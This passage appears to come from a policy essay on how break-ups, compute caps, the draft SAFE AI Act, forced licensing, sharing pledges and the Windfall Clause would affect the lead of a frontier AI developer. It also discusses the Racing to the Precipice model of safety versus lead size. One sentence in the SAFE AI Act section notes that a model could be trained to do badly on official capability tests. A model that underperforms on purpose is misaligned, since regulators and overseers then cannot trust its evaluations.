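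A break-up might be easier for an AI developer than for an oil company in one respect, because each successor company could keep a complete copy of the models and code, while only one could keep a given refinery. The successors would still have to divide the chips, contracts and staff. If a court split a leader with 100 units of compute into two companies with 50 each, a rival with 80 would have 1.6 times as much compute as either of them. The original leader had only 1.25 times as much as the rival.

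### How the design of a cap decides who gains

A compute cap doesn't require proof of misconduct, and it can take effect before anyone has a monopoly. Its effect on the lead depends almost entirely on its design. The table starts with 100 units of compute for the leader and 80 for the follower, and assumes that without a cap these would grow 4x and 3x a year, respectively. The world's total starts at 1,000 units and grows 2.6x a year.

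| Rule | Compute after 1 year | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 400 and 240 | 1.67 | 2.96 |
| Nobody may have more than 100 units | 100 and 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nobody may more than double in a year | 200 and 160 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nobody may add more than 100 units a year | 200 and 180 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Nobody may have more than 10% of world compute | 260 and 240 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

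With a ceiling at 100 units, a follower that triples each year catches up in ln(1.25) ÷ ln(3), or about 0.2 years (under two and a half months). An equal limit on percentage growth keeps the ratio at 1.25. It also lengthens the lead in time, because a follower that can only double each year needs almost four months to reach the leader's present level. A regulator that wanted to slow AI down without choosing a winner might pick the growth limit because it looks neutral, but that would protect whoever was already ahead.

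A limit on each developer's share of world compute lets the industry keep growing. The follower catches up after about 19 months, and both can then grow as fast as the world's supply. The US communications regulator introduced a similar rule for mobile phone companies in 1994. In most areas, no company could hold more than 45 of the 180 megahertz of radio spectrum then available, which left room for at least four companies. The regulator dropped the cap in 2003, and within about two years mergers had reduced the number of national carriers from six to four. The cap may not have been the only thing preventing those mergers, but it did stop any one company from buying up an input that every competitor needed.

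Caps also push competition into whatever they don't limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of the largest warships of the United States, Britain and Japan to 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. The countries then competed in cruisers, whose number the treaty didn't limit. A follower also has little reason to keep to a rule that makes its position permanent, and Japan, which the ratio kept in third place, withdrew at the end of 1936.

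Better methods would be the AI equivalent of cruisers, since they could still let one developer pull ahead of another with the same number of chips. A cap on the size of a single training run would leave even more room to pull ahead, because a developer could use its other chips for experiments.

The effect of a compute cap also depends on whether it counts the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little hardware, so a cap on ownership would hardly affect them, while Google and Amazon might exceed it through chips they rent to others. To enforce a cap on use, regulators would have to track rented chips across many cloud companies and countries. They could instead cap only the compute used for research, which would break the reinvestment loop that turns income into better models while still letting the developer serve any number of customers. But the same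 chips can do research and serve customers, so inspectors would need to see in detail what each data center was running.

### The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted a US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that could lead to limits of this kind. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would let CAISI, the AI testing center in the Commerce Department, require developers to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

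The quoted words don't set a limit, so the effect on a lead would depend on how CAISI applied them. If each developer had its own limit, and the leader's was 4x a year while the follower's was 3x, the ratio between them would widen as it would without a rule. If CAISI limited only models that went beyond the current frontier, followers could catch up while the leader waited.

Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on capabilities also covers gains from better methods. But it is harder to enforce, because a developer can hide what a model can do or train it to do badly on the official test. Suppose the limit is 10 points a year on some index, and the leader is 5 points ahead. If both developers advance at the limit, the leader stays 5 points, or six months, ahead. Without the limit, if both advanced 20 points a year, the same gap would be a lead of only three months.

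The draft has no legal force. Its sponsors must still introduce it as a bill, and any bill they introduce before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse unless it passes by then. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop dangerous models almost immediately. If the leader grew 4x a year and its rival 3x, the ratio between them would widen from 1.25 to 1.92 in those 18 months.

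If Congress passes the draft, developers may challenge the limits in court. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance. The draft explicitly mentions growth limits, which should help CAISI, but developers would probably still sue over a severe limit based on one phrase.

The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the draft would include civil penalties and let states pass stronger laws. Two other bills would affect a developer's lead less directly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.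 An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and recommend permanent rules, with nationalization among the options (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). None of these bills was law in early December 2026.

Safety rules can widen a lead even if nobody intends it. If approval for a frontier model cost $200 million, a developer with $50 billion of revenue would spend 0.4% of it on approval, and one with $1 billion would spend 20%. Regulators could reduce this effect by paying for the safety tests or by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

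### Making a leader share its technology

Mandatory sharing is meant to narrow the gap by helping followers catch up. A government might require the leader to license its methods, cloud companies to rent compute to everyone on equal terms, or developers to publish their models.

US courts rarely force a company to help its competitors unless it has already broken the law, and in *Trinko* the Supreme Court refused to extend the few exceptions to this rule. EU courts have gone further, and in 2007 upheld an order that Microsoft give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. That order depended on a finding that the information was indispensable. It would be hard to argue the same about an AI developer's methods while several companies build comparable models without them.

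The best evidence on forced licensing comes from the telephone company AT&T. The US government sued it in 1949 for shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment, and wanted it to sell its equipment maker, Western Electric. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. It could charge reasonable fees for later patents, and it had to stay out of most other industries.

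*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared Bell's patents with similar patents from the same fields and years, counting how often later patents by other companies cited each group. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. The study found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about.

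They attribute this to Bell's control of the telephone network. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so a rival that could use the patents for free had hardly anyone to sell to. Bell had no such control in other industries. Forced licensing might similarly help companies that apply AI in medicine or engineering more than it helps a direct competitor of the leader.

The comparison isn't exact. AI developers don't control their customers as Bell controlled the network, so customers can switch to a rival as soon as its model is good enough. A patent also describes the invention in public, so a license only removes a legal barrier, but the leader's advantage in AI lies largely in secret methods and the experience of its staff. A court would have to order the company to explain what it had never published, then check that it had done so honestly.

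Forced sharing also reduces the reward for being first. Suppose an advance costs $10 billion and brings the leader $2 billion of extra profit for each month that nobody else has it. If the leader has to share after six months, it gains $2 billion. If it has to share after four, it would lose $2 billion, so it won't invest. The AT&T decree avoided most of this problem because it gave away old patents and let Bell charge for new ones.

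Equal access to compute would address a different disadvantage, which is price. During the chip shortage, SpaceX charged small customers much more per chip than large ones. A rule that cloud companies must charge everyone the same would remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't give the follower a larger budget or determine who goes without when there are too few chips. A government could reserve part of the supply for smaller developers, but it would then be choosing which followers deserve help.

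Publishing a model's weights would give the most people access to it, but if publication were delayed, it might not change the lead. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, so if the law made every developer publish its models six months after release, followers would usually have something better already. Publication after one month would narrow the gap far more, but it would also give criminals and hostile governments the newest abilities, and this could not be undone. Licensing models to a few approved rivals is therefore less risky, although each rival would still have to protect them from theft.

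### Promises to share

OpenAI made the best-known voluntary promise in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project cared about safety, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

The promise was meant to prevent a dangerous race in the last stage of development. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project met the conditions, and investors have now put in well over $100 billion expecting it to compete. Its April 2026 memo to investors emphasized its compute advantage over Anthropic, which does not suggest that it is preparing to help a rival.

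Keeping the promise would also create a much larger leader. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind by Epoch AI's middle estimates. If OpenAI had put its compute behind Anthropic, the two together would have had 1.85 times as much as Google DeepMind. An agreement between leading competitors to stop competing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A 1984 law, which Congress broadened in 1993, reduces the legal risk of joint research but doesn't allow companies to stop competing altogether. OpenAI would probably want the government's approval first.

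*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes sharing money instead of technology. A developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that were enormous compared with the world economy, long before it had such profits. In one illustrative schedule, it would give away none of its annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of those between 1% and 10%.

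Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a developer earns a profit of $2 trillion, or 2%. It would owe $9 billion on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and $200 billion on the part above 1%. It would keep nearly 90% of its profit, so the clause would do little to slow its growth. A company that reinvests heavily might owe even less, because spending on rented chips and experiments counts as a cost and reduces its profit. The proposal makes more sense as a way to share the benefits after one company has won than as a way to keep the competition close.

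### One careful leader or several rivals

The case for any of these measures depends partly on whether a large lead is dangerous. Some people who worry about AI safety would prefer one developer to be well ahead, because it could stop and test a dangerous model without losing first place.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) put this argument into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Two developers compete to build a very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety slows a developer down by the same amount. If the leader's advantage in ability is Δ, and both developers know it, the leader chooses

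*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Here *e* stands for how much each dislikes the other's victory. At *e* = 1, losing to the other is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 neither cares who wins. To win, the follower has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)·*s*, the value it gets from a safe victory by the leader. The leader therefore picks the highest level of safety at which the follower has no reason to make that cut, which gives the formula.

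| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |

Forced sharing could be dangerous. If it reduced the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 90% between bitter rivals and from 40% to 80% between milder ones, though these percentages are not forecasts. Sharing that helped a developer who stayed in third place would matter much less, because the formula includes only the gap between the first two.

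A little evidence suggests that leaders use their extra time for testing. OpenAI had no close rival when it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it spent more than six months testing and adjusting the model before release. In April 2025, when it had several close rivals, it gave some testers only days to examine new models, according to the *Financial Times*. Other things changed in between, including OpenAI's experience with testing, so competition may not fully explain the difference.

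The opposing argument is that the model leaves out what the winner does afterward. It counts any victory without an accident as a success, even though the winner might use its AI to take power or raise prices without limit. Several close rivals can prevent this, because customers and governments can switch to another developer, as the Pentagon did. A leader with a comfortable advantage might also spend its extra time extending the lead and never do the safety work.

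More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each had an independent 2% chance a year of releasing a catastrophic model, five developers would have a combined chance of almost 10%. A single leader with the same 2% chance of an accident and a 10% chance of abusing its power would be more dangerous than the five. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to show which arrangement is safer, and which danger people fear more tends to depend on how much they trust the likely leader.

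Whether there is one leading AI developer or several may matter less than it seems, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a comfortable lead and both already face pressure to race. Sharing technology between the two would hardly increase that pressure. Releasing their newest models publicly would be far riskier, because it would spread dangerous capabilities as well as commercial ones.

A government can also weaken the trade-off by setting a minimum level of safety for every developer. In the model, if the law required *s* to be at least 0.9 and inspectors could enforce it, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, whatever the size of Δ. The government could then keep several rivals close together without making them more reckless. The draft SAFE AI Act would set such standards and place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before use. The standards would have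 to cover every serious competitor, including those in China, because one developer outside the rules could bring back the pressure to cut corners on safety.
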